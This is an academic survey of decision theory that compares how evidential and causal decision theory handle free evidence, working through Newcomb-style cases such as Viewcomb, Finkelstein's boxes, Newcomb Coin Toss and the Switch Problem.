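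They therefore construct a case, Torture, in which no later choice is at stake. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will release their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he finds out the result, a device shows him a coloured light in each of two rounds. After heads, the light is green with 90% probability and red with 10%. After tails, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it will show red in any future round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

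If John doesn't pay, red is strong evidence of tails, and his credence that he will be tortured is 90%. If he pays, he may see red in both rounds, in which case the second light adds no evidence and the probability of torture is still 90%. Or he may see green and then red, in which case the two lights cancel out and the probability is 50%. He can't tell which sequence he is in, so his credence in torture is somewhere between 50% and 90%. Because this is lower than if he doesn't pay, EDT recommends paying as long as he cares enough about torture compared with a dollar. But paying only makes a warning light less informative, and both CDT and functional decision theory recommend keeping the dollar.

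This is a better example of news management than Viewcomb, because John can't use the evidence for anything and gets no better outcome by spoiling it. But it depends on a disputed view of how someone should reason when he doesn't know what time it is. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red, he should conclude only that he sees red at least once. That is equally likely whether or not he pays, so his credence in torture is about 84% either way, and EDT no longer recommends paying. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument fails on this view. The memory loss matters less, since they can replace John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure they will choose alike.

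### A fault, or a consequence of one-boxing?

In Viewcomb, two-boxing is worth the same whether or not the agent looks first. So she starts refusing to look at exactly the point where EDT starts to favour one-boxing, when the predictor is just better than chance. Below that point, EDT recommends taking both boxes anyway, so she has no reason to avoid looking. Someone who accepts one-boxing, and accepts that the agent will take both boxes once she has seen inside, therefore has no reason to be surprised that she refuses to look.

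Defenders of EDT could escape the refusal by giving up one-boxing. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells explored one way to do this, requiring that an act still look best to the agent once she takes into account that she is about to choose it. They hoped that knowing her decision would already give her whatever evidence the act provides about the box, as noticing a craving does for the smoker, so that two-boxing would come out best. Skyrms doubts that this knowledge has that effect, but he grants it for the sake of argument and asks whether the agent should consider the knowledge at all. It is free evidence, like the peek. If she will two-box after considering it, whatever she learns, then considering it is a sign of two-boxing, and EDT can recommend that she ignore it and take one box. The extra requirement therefore conflicts with EDT's own rule of maximizing expected utility.

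Refusing to look also preserves the usual argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis considers whether a predictor could turn this argument against evidentialists by leaving a million only for people he predicts will make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Lewis answers that the story is inconsistent. If the agent trusts the predictor, whichever choice is a sign of the million has the higher expected utility under EDT, so it isn't irrational by that standard.

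The contradiction disappears once the agent has seen the contents. Her choice is then no longer evidence about what the box contains, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, and a predictor who rewards one-boxing rewards people who violate EDT. If evidentialists had to look and the predictor were very reliable, most of them would leave with $1,000, while people who still took one box after looking would mostly leave with $1 million. *Riches and Rationality* gives an evidentialist's reply in a dialogue. Erica knew that her box was empty, and the richer Fred knew that his held the million. The argument is that they faced different choices because they had different evidence, so his wealth doesn't show that she chose badly. This reply may defend Erica's choice after looking, but it gives her no reason to look if she can avoid it.

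To people who think two-boxing is correct, then, Viewcomb illustrates a mistake that EDT already makes in the original problem. People who think one-boxing is correct should expect an agent that can't commit itself in advance to refuse the evidence. Viewcomb is a separate argument against EDT only for someone who is undecided about Newcomb's problem but confident that a rational agent never turns down free evidence. The medical test may persuade more such people, because it involves no predictor and the agent's two later options are ordinary, though it requires that she can't notice what draws her to the test.

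Even someone persuaded in this way would need a further reason to prefer CDT. In *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, published the same year as Skyrms's demonstration, Patrick Maher argued that an agent who expects to follow CDT later may also have reason to refuse a free observation.

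## 1990 to 2023: causal decision theory refuses free evidence too

By 1990, philosophers already knew that an agent who follows EDT will sometimes turn down free evidence. Skyrms had just extended Good's theorem to CDT, which seemed to give CDT a clear advantage. But the extension relies on a condition that is easy to miss, and Maher found a case that same year in which the condition fails.

### The guarantee and its gap

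An agent who follows CDT doesn't know in advance what she will learn, but she can average her possible later ratings of an act, weighting each by the probability of the result that would lead to it:

Σ_e p(e) · [Σ_K p(K | e) · V(A and K)] = Σ_K p(K) · V(A and K)

The right-hand side is her present rating of the act, so she can't expect evidence to make any particular act look better or worse than it does now. Arntzenius (2007) proves this for CDT in *No Regrets* and shows that it also holds when outcomes are chancy, as long as each K fixes the chance of every outcome given every act. Good's theorem follows, because the agent can switch to a different act if the evidence favours it.

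The equation uses p(K | e) as her credence in K after learning e. But she will also know that she looked, so her credence will be p(K | look and e). The two are equal when looking is no evidence about K, as in the bet on Eclipse. Skyrms says that the experiment must not affect the state, but he doesn't mention the case where performing the experiment is evidence about the state without affecting it.

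### Professor Finkelstein's boxes

Maher uses such an experiment in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, and Dziurosz-Serafinowicz gives a simplified version. A psychologist called Finkelstein shows a volunteer two opaque boxes, one black and one white, with a quarter in each. She may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up. If she wins, she gets both coins, and if she loses, she pays a dollar. Before she decides whether to bet, she may look in the white box, but not in the black one. Finkelstein has already predicted whether she will look, and if he predicted that she would, he left the coin in the black box heads up.

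In units of 50 cents, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −2 and declining is worth 0. She should therefore bet only if her credence that the black coin is heads is above two thirds.

Suppose Finkelstein left the coin tails up if he predicted she wouldn't look, and that he is right 90% of the time in either case. She is 50% confident that she will look, so her credence in heads is 0.5. The white coin is always heads when the black coin is heads, and heads 80% of the time when the black coin is tails.

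If she doesn't look, her credence in heads falls to 0.1, and she declines the bet and gets 0. If she looks, her credence rises to 0.9 before she has seen the white coin. She then bets if the white coin shows heads, which raises her credence to 0.92, and declines if it shows tails, which lowers her credence to 0.

| Black coin | White coin | What she does after looking | Payoff | Credence now | Credence given that she looks |
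|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Bets | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Tails | Heads | Bets | −2 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Tails | Tails | Declines | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

CDT weights these payoffs by her credences now, because looking doesn't move the coins:

Looking: 0.50 × 1 + 0.40 × (−2) + 0.10 × 0 = −0.3

Not looking is worth 0, so CDT recommends refusing the look.

By her present credences, heads on the white coin would raise the probability of heads on the black coin only from 0.5 to 0.56, which is too low for a bet. So she now regards the bet she would make after looking as a mistake. She would make it because she would then count her decision to look as evidence, which CDT leaves out when she is deciding whether to look.

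EDT uses the last column of the table, so looking is worth 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74, and EDT recommends it. The recommendations are the reverse of those in the previous section's medical test, where EDT refused free evidence that CDT recommended.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also finds that CDT recommends refusing to look with a 90% predictor and these payoffs. He calculates the value of looking as −0.777, compared with 0 for not looking. But his figures are inconsistent. He assumes that if she looks, her credence in heads will become 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability. That averages 0.6, but a 90% predictor requires 0.9. Using the white coin described above removes the inconsistency, and CDT still recommends refusing.

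The refusal depends on her being unable to control what she does later. If she could commit now to declining the bet whatever she saw, looking would be worth 0, the same as not looking. Maher shows more generally that CDT never recommends against a free observation if the agent can control her future choices.

He also shows that an agent who expects to keep using CDT may have reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the agent is 50% confident that the opaque box is full. After she chooses, but before she opens anything, someone will offer her a bet that pays $1,000 if the opaque box is empty and costs her $5,000 if it is full. If she takes both boxes, she will be 90% confident that the opaque box is empty, so the bet will seem to be worth $400 and she will accept it. If she takes one box, she will decline. By her present credences, the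 bet is worth −$2,000, which outweighs the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes. CDT therefore recommends taking one box, so that she avoids a bet that CDT would later recommend accepting.

### Acts that still look best once chosen

The volunteer goes wrong because she ignores what her looking would indicate, so an obvious repair is to make her consider it. Jeffrey had already added a requirement to EDT that does this, in order to deal with Newcomb's problem. He required that an act be ratifiable, which *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* explains as still looking best on the supposition that the agent chooses it. According to Schwarz, adding this requirement to CDT was a popular response to apparent counterexamples in the early 1980s.

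To define it for CDT, let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of B by the credences the agent has on the supposition that she does A:

U(B | A) = Σ_K p(K | A) · V(B and K)

An act A is ratifiable if U(B | A) is no higher than U(A | A) for any alternative B. In Newcomb's problem with a 60% predictor, two-boxing is ratifiable because if the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box has a 40% chance of being full, so two-boxing is worth $401,000 and one-boxing would be worth $400,000. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because if she takes one box, one-boxing is worth $600,000 but two-boxing would be worth $601,000.

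EDT uses some of the same numbers as ratifiability, since U(A | A) is the evidential expected utility of A. But EDT compares U(A | A) with U(B | B), evaluating each act by the credences conditional on that act, while ratifiability evaluates both acts by the credences conditional on one of them.

Skyrms thought that CDT would lead an agent to ratifiable acts almost automatically. As she leans towards an act, she gets evidence about the world. This evidence is free, so by Good's theorem it seems she should use it, and she will then turn away from an act that looks worse the closer she comes to choosing it. Skyrms says "almost" partly because an agent who always waited for more free information would never act. The agent may also keep changing her mind. Skyrms imagines a demon who predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts money in the other. Each box looks better as the agent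 leans towards the other, and if she might never decide, further deliberation isn't free.

This kind of deliberation doesn't lead the volunteer to look in the white box if she starts out 50% confident that she will. Looking is then worth −0.3, so she leans against it. That lowers her credence that the black coin is heads, which makes the bet she would place after looking seem even worse. She ends up sure that she won't look, and by then looking is worth −1.34. If she had started out more than about 64% confident that she would look, looking would have had a positive value and she would have ended up sure that she would look. Both acts are ratifiable, and which one she settles on depends on how confident she was at the start that she would look.

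### A theorem about looking

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz considers a rule called principled ratificationism, which forbids an agent to choose an unratifiable act. He proves that looking at free evidence is always ratifiable under seven assumptions:

1. The agent trusts her later credences, as in Skyrms's generalization of Good's theorem.
2. After the first choice, she knows whether she looked.
3. She values ending up with certain credences exactly as much as taking the terminal act she would choose with them.
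4. Looking is evidence about K.
5. Not looking is no evidence about K.
6. Her first choice doesn't change the value of any terminal act in any K.
7. The terminal acts are no evidence about K.

The proof is Good's, with every credence made conditional on looking. Let A₀ be the terminal act she would choose if she didn't look. On the supposition that she looks, the two options are worth:

U(look | look) = Σ_e p(e | look) · [max over A of Σ_K p(K | look and e) · V(A and K)]

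U(don't look | look) = Σ_K p(K | look) · V(A₀ and K)

Her credence p(K | look) is the average of the credences she might have after looking, so she can rewrite the second line:

U(don't look | look) = Σ_e p(e | look) · [Σ_K p(K | look and e) · V(A₀ and K)]

Both lines now have the same weights, so looking comes out at least as high as not looking, as in Good's proof.

The proof doesn't need assumptions 4 and 5, which conflict with each other. The agent's credence in K is a weighted average of her credence in K given that she looks and her credence in K given that she doesn't. If her credence in K equals the second of these, it must also equal the first, as long as she thinks there is some chance that she will look.

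Not looking, by contrast, can be unratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz shows this with a version of the game in which the black coin is heads with probability 0.6 if the volunteer looks and 0.5 if she doesn't. His figures imply that the white coin is heads two thirds of the time when the black coin is heads, and a quarter of the time when the black coin is tails. If she looks and sees that the white coin is heads, her credence that the black coin is heads will be 0.8 and she will bet. If she sees tails, it will be 0.4 and she will decline.

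Suppose she decides not to look. Her credence is 0.5, so she declines the bet and gets 0. By the same credences, if she had looked, she would have won the bet with probability 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 and lost it with probability 0.5 × 1/4 = 1/8, for an expected value of 1/3 − 2/8, or about 0.083. Not looking is therefore unratifiable, and looking is the only act the rule permits.

### How much the theorem achieves

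EDT and ordinary CDT also recommend looking in that last version, so ratificationism doesn't correct a refusal there. CDT does refuse in the version with the 90% predictor, but both looking and not looking are ratifiable in that case, so ratificationism permits the volunteer to look but doesn't require it.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the rule never requires looking when CDT recommends against it. The agent's present credences are an average of her credences on the supposition that she looks and her credences on the supposition that she refuses. CDT's overall comparison of the two options is therefore an average of the comparisons made on each supposition. By the theorem, looking does at least as well as refusing on the supposition that she looks. So if refusing does better overall, it must do better on the supposition that she refuses, which makes it ratifiable.

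An agent with two ratifiable options must choose between them. Skyrms mentions William Harper's proposal to choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility by the agent's initial credences. In the version with the 90% predictor, an agent who follows this proposal again refuses to look, since looking has an expected utility of −0.3 and not looking has an expected utility of 0. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves open whether more elaborate forms of ratificationism can always permit looking.

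The seventh assumption restricts the theorem further, excluding Viewcomb because the agent's choice of boxes there is evidence about the million if she hasn't looked. Looking is still ratifiable in Viewcomb, since two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice whether or not she looks, and so looking makes no difference to her payoff.

But the assumption is needed, as Schwarz's case of the psychologist and the note shows. If the woman reads the note, which is right 90% of the time, she expects 90 cents. She also knows that the psychologist put the dollar in whichever box she would have taken without reading the note, so she would have got the whole dollar by leaving the note unread. Reading the note is therefore unratifiable. The case violates the seventh assumption, because taking the black box without reading the note is a sign that the dollar is there.

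Ratificationism also has a problem unrelated to gathering evidence. In Psychopath Button, a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, a man can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, he is fairly sure he isn't one, and he very much doesn't want to die. But he thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. In Arntzenius's numerical version, pressing is worth 10 if the man is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 1% now, 90% given that he presses and 0% given that he doesn't.

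CDT recommends pressing, which is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But once he is sure that he will press, pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, so it is unratifiable. If he becomes sure that he won't press, he also becomes sure that he is not a psychopath, and pressing is then worth 10, so not pressing is unratifiable too. A rule that forbids unratifiable acts therefore rules out both options, although most people would say that he should not press, as EDT recommends.

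This matters for the theorem because sophisticated choice requires an agent to predict her terminal act. Suppose the man could first take a free test for psychopathy. To decide whether to take it, he has to compare taking it with declining it, but he can't use ratificationism to predict what he will do if he declines. The seventh assumption removes this difficulty by requiring that some terminal act always be ratifiable.

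Arntzenius avoids the dilemma by letting the man adjust his credences gradually. As he leans towards pressing, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath. He stops adjusting when that credence reaches one in eleven, because pressing and not pressing then look equally good. But this solution settles how confident he should be that he will press, not whether he should press. Arntzenius calls this "odd, to say the least".

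### What refusals can decide

The principle that a rational agent never refuses free evidence is no reason to choose CDT over EDT, because both theories violate it. The principle is also doubtful, because the woman with the note does better by leaving it unread, and she can work this out in advance without relying on any disputed theory.

Narrower principles still separate the theories. One is that an agent should never refuse free evidence that would settle which K is actual. CDT satisfies this, because an agent who knows which K is actual takes the best act in that K, and she can't do better by staying ignorant. The volunteer refuses to look only because the white coin leaves her uncertain about the black one. Another is that an agent should never refuse free evidence if she can control what she does afterwards. Maher shows that CDT also satisfies this.

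EDT violates both in the medical test. The test is perfectly accurate, and the woman approves of what she would do after it, so being able to commit in advance wouldn't help. The best example to support the claim that EDT mishandles free evidence is therefore one in which looking is a bad sign in itself, rather than one like Viewcomb, where a commitment would remove the problem.

Even so, the medical test example is unlikely to persuade a committed one-boxer, because she already treats her choice as evidence about something she can't change.

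## 2008 to 2024: do predictable changes of mind refute evidential decision theory?

To persuade a one-boxer, a critic of EDT needs to find a fault that the one-boxer would also consider a fault. Since 2008, critics have looked for one in the way EDT's advice changes over time. An agent who follows EDT can sometimes foresee that new evidence will reverse her preference between two acts, whatever the evidence turns out to be. In Viewcomb, she avoids the reversal by not looking at the evidence. In later cases, the reversal costs her money, or EDT lets her bring it about whenever she likes.

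### Foreseeable regret

Arntzenius thinks that a rational agent shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions. In *No Regrets* he turns this into a principle called Weak Desire Reflection. Under this principle, if an agent only conditionalizes on new evidence between now and later, her present rating of an act should equal the average of the ratings she might give it later, weighted by how likely she now thinks each one is.

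He supports the principle by imagining a friend who starts with the agent's own credences and utilities and then learns more. The friend can't share the information and can only advise the agent what to do. Surely she should take the advice. Her later self is the same kind of adviser, since it will have the same utilities and more evidence.

CDT satisfies the principle, by the equation in the previous section. EDT doesn't, because it rates an act A by the agent's credence in each outcome O given A. She can divide that credence according to what she might learn:

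p(O | A) = Σ_e p(e | A) · p(O | A and e)

But the average of the conditional credences she might have later is:

Σ_e p(e) · p(O | A and e)

The weights differ whenever A is evidence about what she will learn. In Viewcomb, one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full, so the two sums differ.

An evidentialist can resist the argument from the friend. In Newcomb's problem she already knows that a friend who had looked inside the opaque box would say "take both", so she learns nothing about the box from the advice, and people who follow it mostly find the box empty. The principle by itself is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who has thought about Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius then describes an agent who violates the principle and loses money.

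### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Mary follows EDT and bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. Before each game she must take one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

With no further information, the bets are worth:

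Yankees: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.70

Mary would bet on the Yankees, but just before she chooses, someone who perfectly predicts both her bets and the games tells her whether she will win. If he says she will win, a bet on the Yankees wins her $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If he says she will lose, a bet on the Yankees loses her $2 and a bet on the Red Sox only $1. Either way, EDT recommends the Red Sox. She therefore bets on the weaker team every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game, when she would have made an average of 70 cents a game without the prediction.

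Mary would pay up to $1.40 a game to silence him. By the division used earlier for the medical test, the gain G from fitting her bet to the announcement is $1, because switching to the Red Sox is $1 better after either announcement. The news N is −$2.40, because if she listens she will bet on the Red Sox and so will probably hear that she is going to lose, whereas people who bet on the Yankees usually win.

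Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, make two objections. One is that the example is subtly incoherent. Here they draw on Michael Dummett's work on whether anyone could believe that an act brings about a past event. Dummett thought that nobody could believe this while also believing that the act was up to her and that she could find out beforehand, whatever she intended, whether the event had happened. Mary's position is similar. Once she has heard the announcement, she takes her bet to be a sure sign of who will win, yet she also thinks that the Yankees win 90% of games however she bets. These beliefs are consistent as claims about frequencies, since the predictor can tell a Red Sox backer nine times out of ten that she will lose. The difficulty is her belief that both bets are still open. If she hears that she will win, and the Yankees are in fact going to win,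 she will not bet on the Red Sox.

Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Wells, who accepts that Arntzenius's argument fails, explains why in terms of Mary's evidence. Backing the Yankees does better on average across all games, and EDT recommends it to someone who has not heard whether they will win. But among bettors who have heard that they will win, those who back the Red Sox make more, and among bettors who have heard that they will lose, those who back the Red Sox lose less. EDT never recommends that Mary take the bet that does worse among people with her evidence.

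In a 2021 blog post that shares its title with Lewis's paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Schwarz objects that comparing people who have the same evidence at the moment of choice means judging decisions by EDT's own standard. He would rather compare people who differ only in what they control, and among them two-boxers do better than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. He admits that he has no neutral argument for his comparison either, and concludes that appeals to who ends up richer always beg the question.

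Arntzenius also needs the follower of CDT to do better than Mary. He says that a follower of CDT will always back the Yankees, but in a footnote he assumes that she has no credences about which bet she will make. Wells shows that without this assumption, she can't settle on the Yankees if she has heard that she will lose. CDT favours the Yankees only if her credence that they will win is above two thirds, and in this case they will win only if she bets on the Red Sox. So the more confident she is that she will back the Yankees, the worse that bet looks. If she foresees this, she too will pay to silence the predictor.

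The comparison with CDT therefore depends on what the case stipulates about credences. Mary herself loses because she cannot keep to a plan. Before the announcement, EDT prefers the plan of backing the Yankees whatever she hears. Each bet she later makes is the better one on the evidence she then has, so the case gives a one-boxer no new reason to think EDT misjudges those bets.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

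Two-boxers usually say that one-boxers end up richer because they had better opportunities. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges this defence using Frankfurt cases from the literature on free will. In these cases, someone stands ready to make an agent act in a certain way but never needs to, because the agent does so of her own accord. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't defend two-boxers by saying that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million.

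Wells accepts the defence and looks for a case in which it is unavailable to the other side. He wants everyone to have the same opportunities and followers of EDT to end up poorer anyway. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin settles whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the contents, and she can either pay $3,000 for the box or have it for nothing:

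| | Cheque | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Take it for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Buy it | +$3,000 | −$7,000 |

On either theory, taking the box for free is worth $1,000 and buying it is worth −$2,000. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box and then sets a light. He turns it on if the box contains the cheque and he forecasts that she will take it for free. He turns it off if the box contains the invoice and he forecasts that she will buy. Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

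Suppose the predictor is never wrong. The table gives the probability of the cheque, and the value of each act, once the agent has seen the light:

| Light | Cheque, if she buys | Value of buying | Cheque, if she takes it free | Value of taking it free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | $3,000 | 2/3 | $2,667 |
| Off | 1/3 | −$3,667 | 0 | −$4,000 |

EDT recommends buying whatever she sees, even though she could have the same box for free. The coin toss and the forecast are independent, so before she sees the light, her choice is no evidence about the contents. But the light depends on both the toss and the forecast. Suppose someone finds a wet lawn and knows that only rain or a sprinkler could have wet it. If she learns that the sprinkler was off, she can infer that it rained. Similarly, once the agent sees the light, the forecast becomes evidence about the contents, and her choice is evidence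 about the forecast.

Suppose the agent foresees that she will buy the box after looking. The probability of the cheque is still 50%, so she expects to make $3,000 half the time and lose $7,000 the other half, which makes looking worth −$2,000. Paying the fee and taking the box for free is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, so she pays the fee. A follower of CDT never buys the box, because buying leaves her $3,000 worse off whatever it contains. She looks at the light, ignores it and makes $1,000 on average. A fair coin toss determined the contents of the box before anyone made a forecast, so the evidentialist can't explain her losses by saying she was given a worse box.

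According to EDT, buying is better only if it raises the probability of the cheque by more than 0.3, which is the price divided by the $10,000 difference between the cheque and the invoice. With these amounts, the predictor has to be right about 97% of the time. Wells also does the calculation for 99% and gets the same recommendations.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells has not described any decision problem in which his claim is true. He derives four problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, agree that Wells is comparing agents who face different problems, because the two agents have different credences about what they will do after looking.

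Giving the agents the same credences does remove the disagreement at the first stage. On both theories, looking is worth $1,000 to an agent who expects to take the box for free afterwards and −$2,000 to an agent who expects to buy it. The fee option is worth −$1,000 to both. The theories disagree after the light comes on, but people who then buy the box make $3,000 every time, while people who take it for free average $2,667.

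Still, Wells had a reason to give the agents different credences, since each correctly expects to keep following her own theory. Ahmed's reply shows that no single choice in the example is a mistake by EDT's standards. But the reply doesn't help someone who is wondering which kind of agent to be before she faces the problem, because she can foresee that self-aware followers of EDT will lose money and those of CDT will gain it.

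Defenders of EDT can also say that the agent loses only because she can't bind herself to a plan. If she could commit to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so, and she would do as well as her rival. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, this doesn't count against the rule. Meacham rejects this claim in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009).

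Wells rejects it too, because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. He argues that a theory's bad advice in the original problem isn't excused by what it recommends in that one. He adds that a follower of CDT can't bind herself either and still does better, so the lack of binding can't explain why a follower of EDT does worse. He would excuse a theory only if no rival could avoid the same result without binding, and CDT does avoid it.

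The agent therefore pays the $2,000 fee because she cannot keep a plan, but she buys after the light comes on because of how EDT values acts. She gives up $3,000 for a sign of the cheque, much as a one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a sign of the million. Someone who is happy to one-box has no obvious reason to object to the purchase. She may still be troubled that, before seeing the light, she would choose not to be someone who buys, whereas in Newcomb's problem she would choose from the start to be a one-boxer.

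In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Brian Weatherson says he finds Wells's case convincing but not everyone does, so he offers another. In his game, a player sees the result of a coin toss that her opponent, an expert predictor, can't see, and then chooses between Up and Down. He claims that followers of EDT foreseeably do worse in this game than followers of some prominent versions of CDT. He concludes that evidentialists can't consistently treat foreseeable losses as proof of irrationality. That takes away their favourite argument against two-boxing, though it doesn't show that EDT is false.

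### The Switch Problem

An agent can also foresee a change of mind without losing anything by it. Wells describes such a case in *Evidence and Rationalization*, where he asks whether someone who ought to study for a test can rationally make it true that she no longer ought to. Reading about whether studying works might do this, but she can't be sure beforehand that it will. Wells thinks no good theory of rationality would let her guarantee it, and he argues that EDT does.

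In the Switch Problem, one of two opaque boxes, A and B, contains $100. Sue may take one of them. A red switch and a green switch are hidden from her, and before choosing a box she may look at one switch but not both. A predictor has already forecast which box she will take, and used coin tosses to place the money and set the switches. For each forecast, four arrangements are equally likely:

| Forecast | Money in | Red switch | Green switch |
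|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | on | on |
| A | A | off | on |
| A | B | off | on |
| A | B | off | off |
| B | B | on | on |
| B | B | on | off |
| B | A | on | off |
| B | A | off | off |

Suppose again that the predictor is never wrong. If Sue sees that the red switch is on and takes A, only the first row is possible, so she will get the $100. If she takes B, three rows are possible, and the money is in B in two of them. The other values follow in the same way:

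| What Sue sees | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Red on | $100 | $66.67 |
| Red off | $33.33 | $0 |
| Green on | $66.67 | $100 |
| Green off | $0 | $33.33 |

So she knows before she looks that EDT will require her to take A if she looks at the red switch and B if she looks at the green switch.

At the start, EDT permits her to do anything. Taking either box at once is worth $50, because whichever box she takes, a fair coin has decided whether the money is in it. If she looks at the red switch she will take A, and when the forecast is A the red switch is on a quarter of the time. Looking at it is therefore worth:

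0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 33.33 = 50

By symmetry, looking at the green switch is also worth $50. EDT permits Sue to look at it in order to get a reason to take box B.

EDT doesn't tell Sue to refuse free evidence here, and she loses nothing by looking, so neither Good's theorem nor an appeal to riches counts against it. Wells objects that EDT allows Sue to decide what it will require of her. Echoing Lewis, he calls this "an irrational policy of managing its own requirements". In Viewcomb, an adviser who followed EDT would at least tell the client not to look. Here, the adviser would tell Sue that B is permitted, that it will be forbidden once Sue has seen the red switch, and that Sue is free to look.

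Wells illustrates this by giving Sue a partner, Lu, who also follows EDT and will share the winnings. They have no common language. Sue looks at the red switch and finds it on, and Lu looks at the green one and finds it off. Sue reaches for A, Lu grabs her arm and points to B, and they start to fight. People with different evidence often disagree, but Sue and Lu knew before they looked that they would fight and which option each would favor.

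The table of arrangements also shows, though Wells doesn't mention it, that someone who knew both switch settings would value the boxes equally in every case. For example, if the red switch is on and the green switch is off, the money is equally likely to be in either box. Each woman prefers one box only because she knows one setting without the other, and her preference would disappear if they could talk. This makes the fight look sillier, but it also suggests a defence of EDT. Partial evidence can mislead people in ways that fuller evidence corrects, and Sue's preference for A does her no harm in the meantime.

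Under CDT, by contrast, Sue can't foresee which way the advice will change, if it changes at all. If she thinks she is equally likely to take either box, CDT values both at $50 whatever she sees. If she is sure that she will take A, CDT requires A when she finds the red switch on and B when she finds it off.

Wells considers the objection that he is again comparing agents with different credences, since the follower of EDT expects to follow EDT after looking and the follower of CDT doesn't. He replies by imagining a follower of CDT who mistakenly expects to follow EDT. She will think that looking at the green switch commits her to B, but according to Wells, CDT will permit either box whatever she sees.

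In that last step he overlooks his own result about an agent who is sure which box she will take. Once this woman has looked at the green switch, she is sure that she will take B, so CDT will require B if the switch is on and A if it is off. Wells's conclusion still holds, because she can't know beforehand which box CDT will require. So the difference between the theories in this case doesn't depend on giving the agents different credences, and his argument is stronger here than in Newcomb Coin Toss.

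The pattern doesn't depend on a perfect predictor either. Neither box costs anything, so the slightest difference in probability decides between them, and any predictor who is better than chance produces the same pattern. Keeping to a plan is irrelevant too, since Sue has no preference at the start that she later abandons. If there is a fault, it lies in how EDT values the boxes after she has looked.

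Wells concedes that he has no proof that rational agents can't change what they are required to do by choosing what to look at. Sue's case is also milder than that of the student who ought to study, because both boxes were permissible to begin with. Wells tries to remove this difference by adding a one-cent prize for looking at a switch. Taking B at once is then forbidden, but Sue can make taking B obligatory by looking at the green switch. The boxes are still equally good apart from the cent, though, and Wells leaves open whether EDT would ever let an agent make an act obligatory when it started out clearly worse. Until someone finds such a case, an evidentialist can reasonably treat the Switch Problem as a curiosity.

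### More red lights

Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that either Arntzenius's bets or Newcomb Coin Toss clearly shows that EDT is at fault. They find it odd that Arntzenius's predictor announces which bets will win and that his argument concerns only long-run results. Their own case, Torture, has no predictor. John sees a red light that warns of torture, and he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. No later decision depends on whether he pays. EDT recommends paying unless he holds the disputed view that he learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once.

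They get around that view with a device from Michael Titelbaum. A second fair coin toss determines whether the light is bright in the first round and dim in the second, or the other way round. John never has the same experience twice, so he no longer has to decide how to count repeated experiences. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, all the major views about such reasoning then agree. Suppose he sees a dim red light. His credence that he will be tortured is then 90% if he doesn't pay and 86.7% if he does.

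A group of 4,000 prisoners, 1,000 for each combination of the two coins, shows where the difference comes from. If none of them pays, 2,000 see a dim red light, and the kidnappers torture 1,800 of those, or 90%. If they all pay whenever they see red, 90 prisoners whose coin landed tails and 90 whose coin landed heads see a dim red light in the second round instead of a dim green one. Now 2,180 prisoners see a dim red light, and the kidnappers torture 1,890 of them, or 86.7%. The kidnappers torture 2,000 of the 4,000 prisoners in either case.

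Even if John pays twice, a drop of 3.3 percentage points in his probability of torture is worth the money according to EDT, as long as he would give more than about $61 to avoid torture. Yet payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers, and they end up poorer. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers end up richer therefore has the same kind of reason to reject EDT's advice here.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare John with someone who gets migraines and subscribes to a service that warns her the day before each one. For an extra fee, the service will also send random false warnings, so that each warning is less alarming. Nobody should buy this, and EDT doesn't recommend it, because buying it wouldn't reduce her migraines. But when a warning arrives, she would be glad to learn that she had bought the false warnings. John pays now because paying is evidence that he also paid in an earlier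 round, which would make his red light less alarming.

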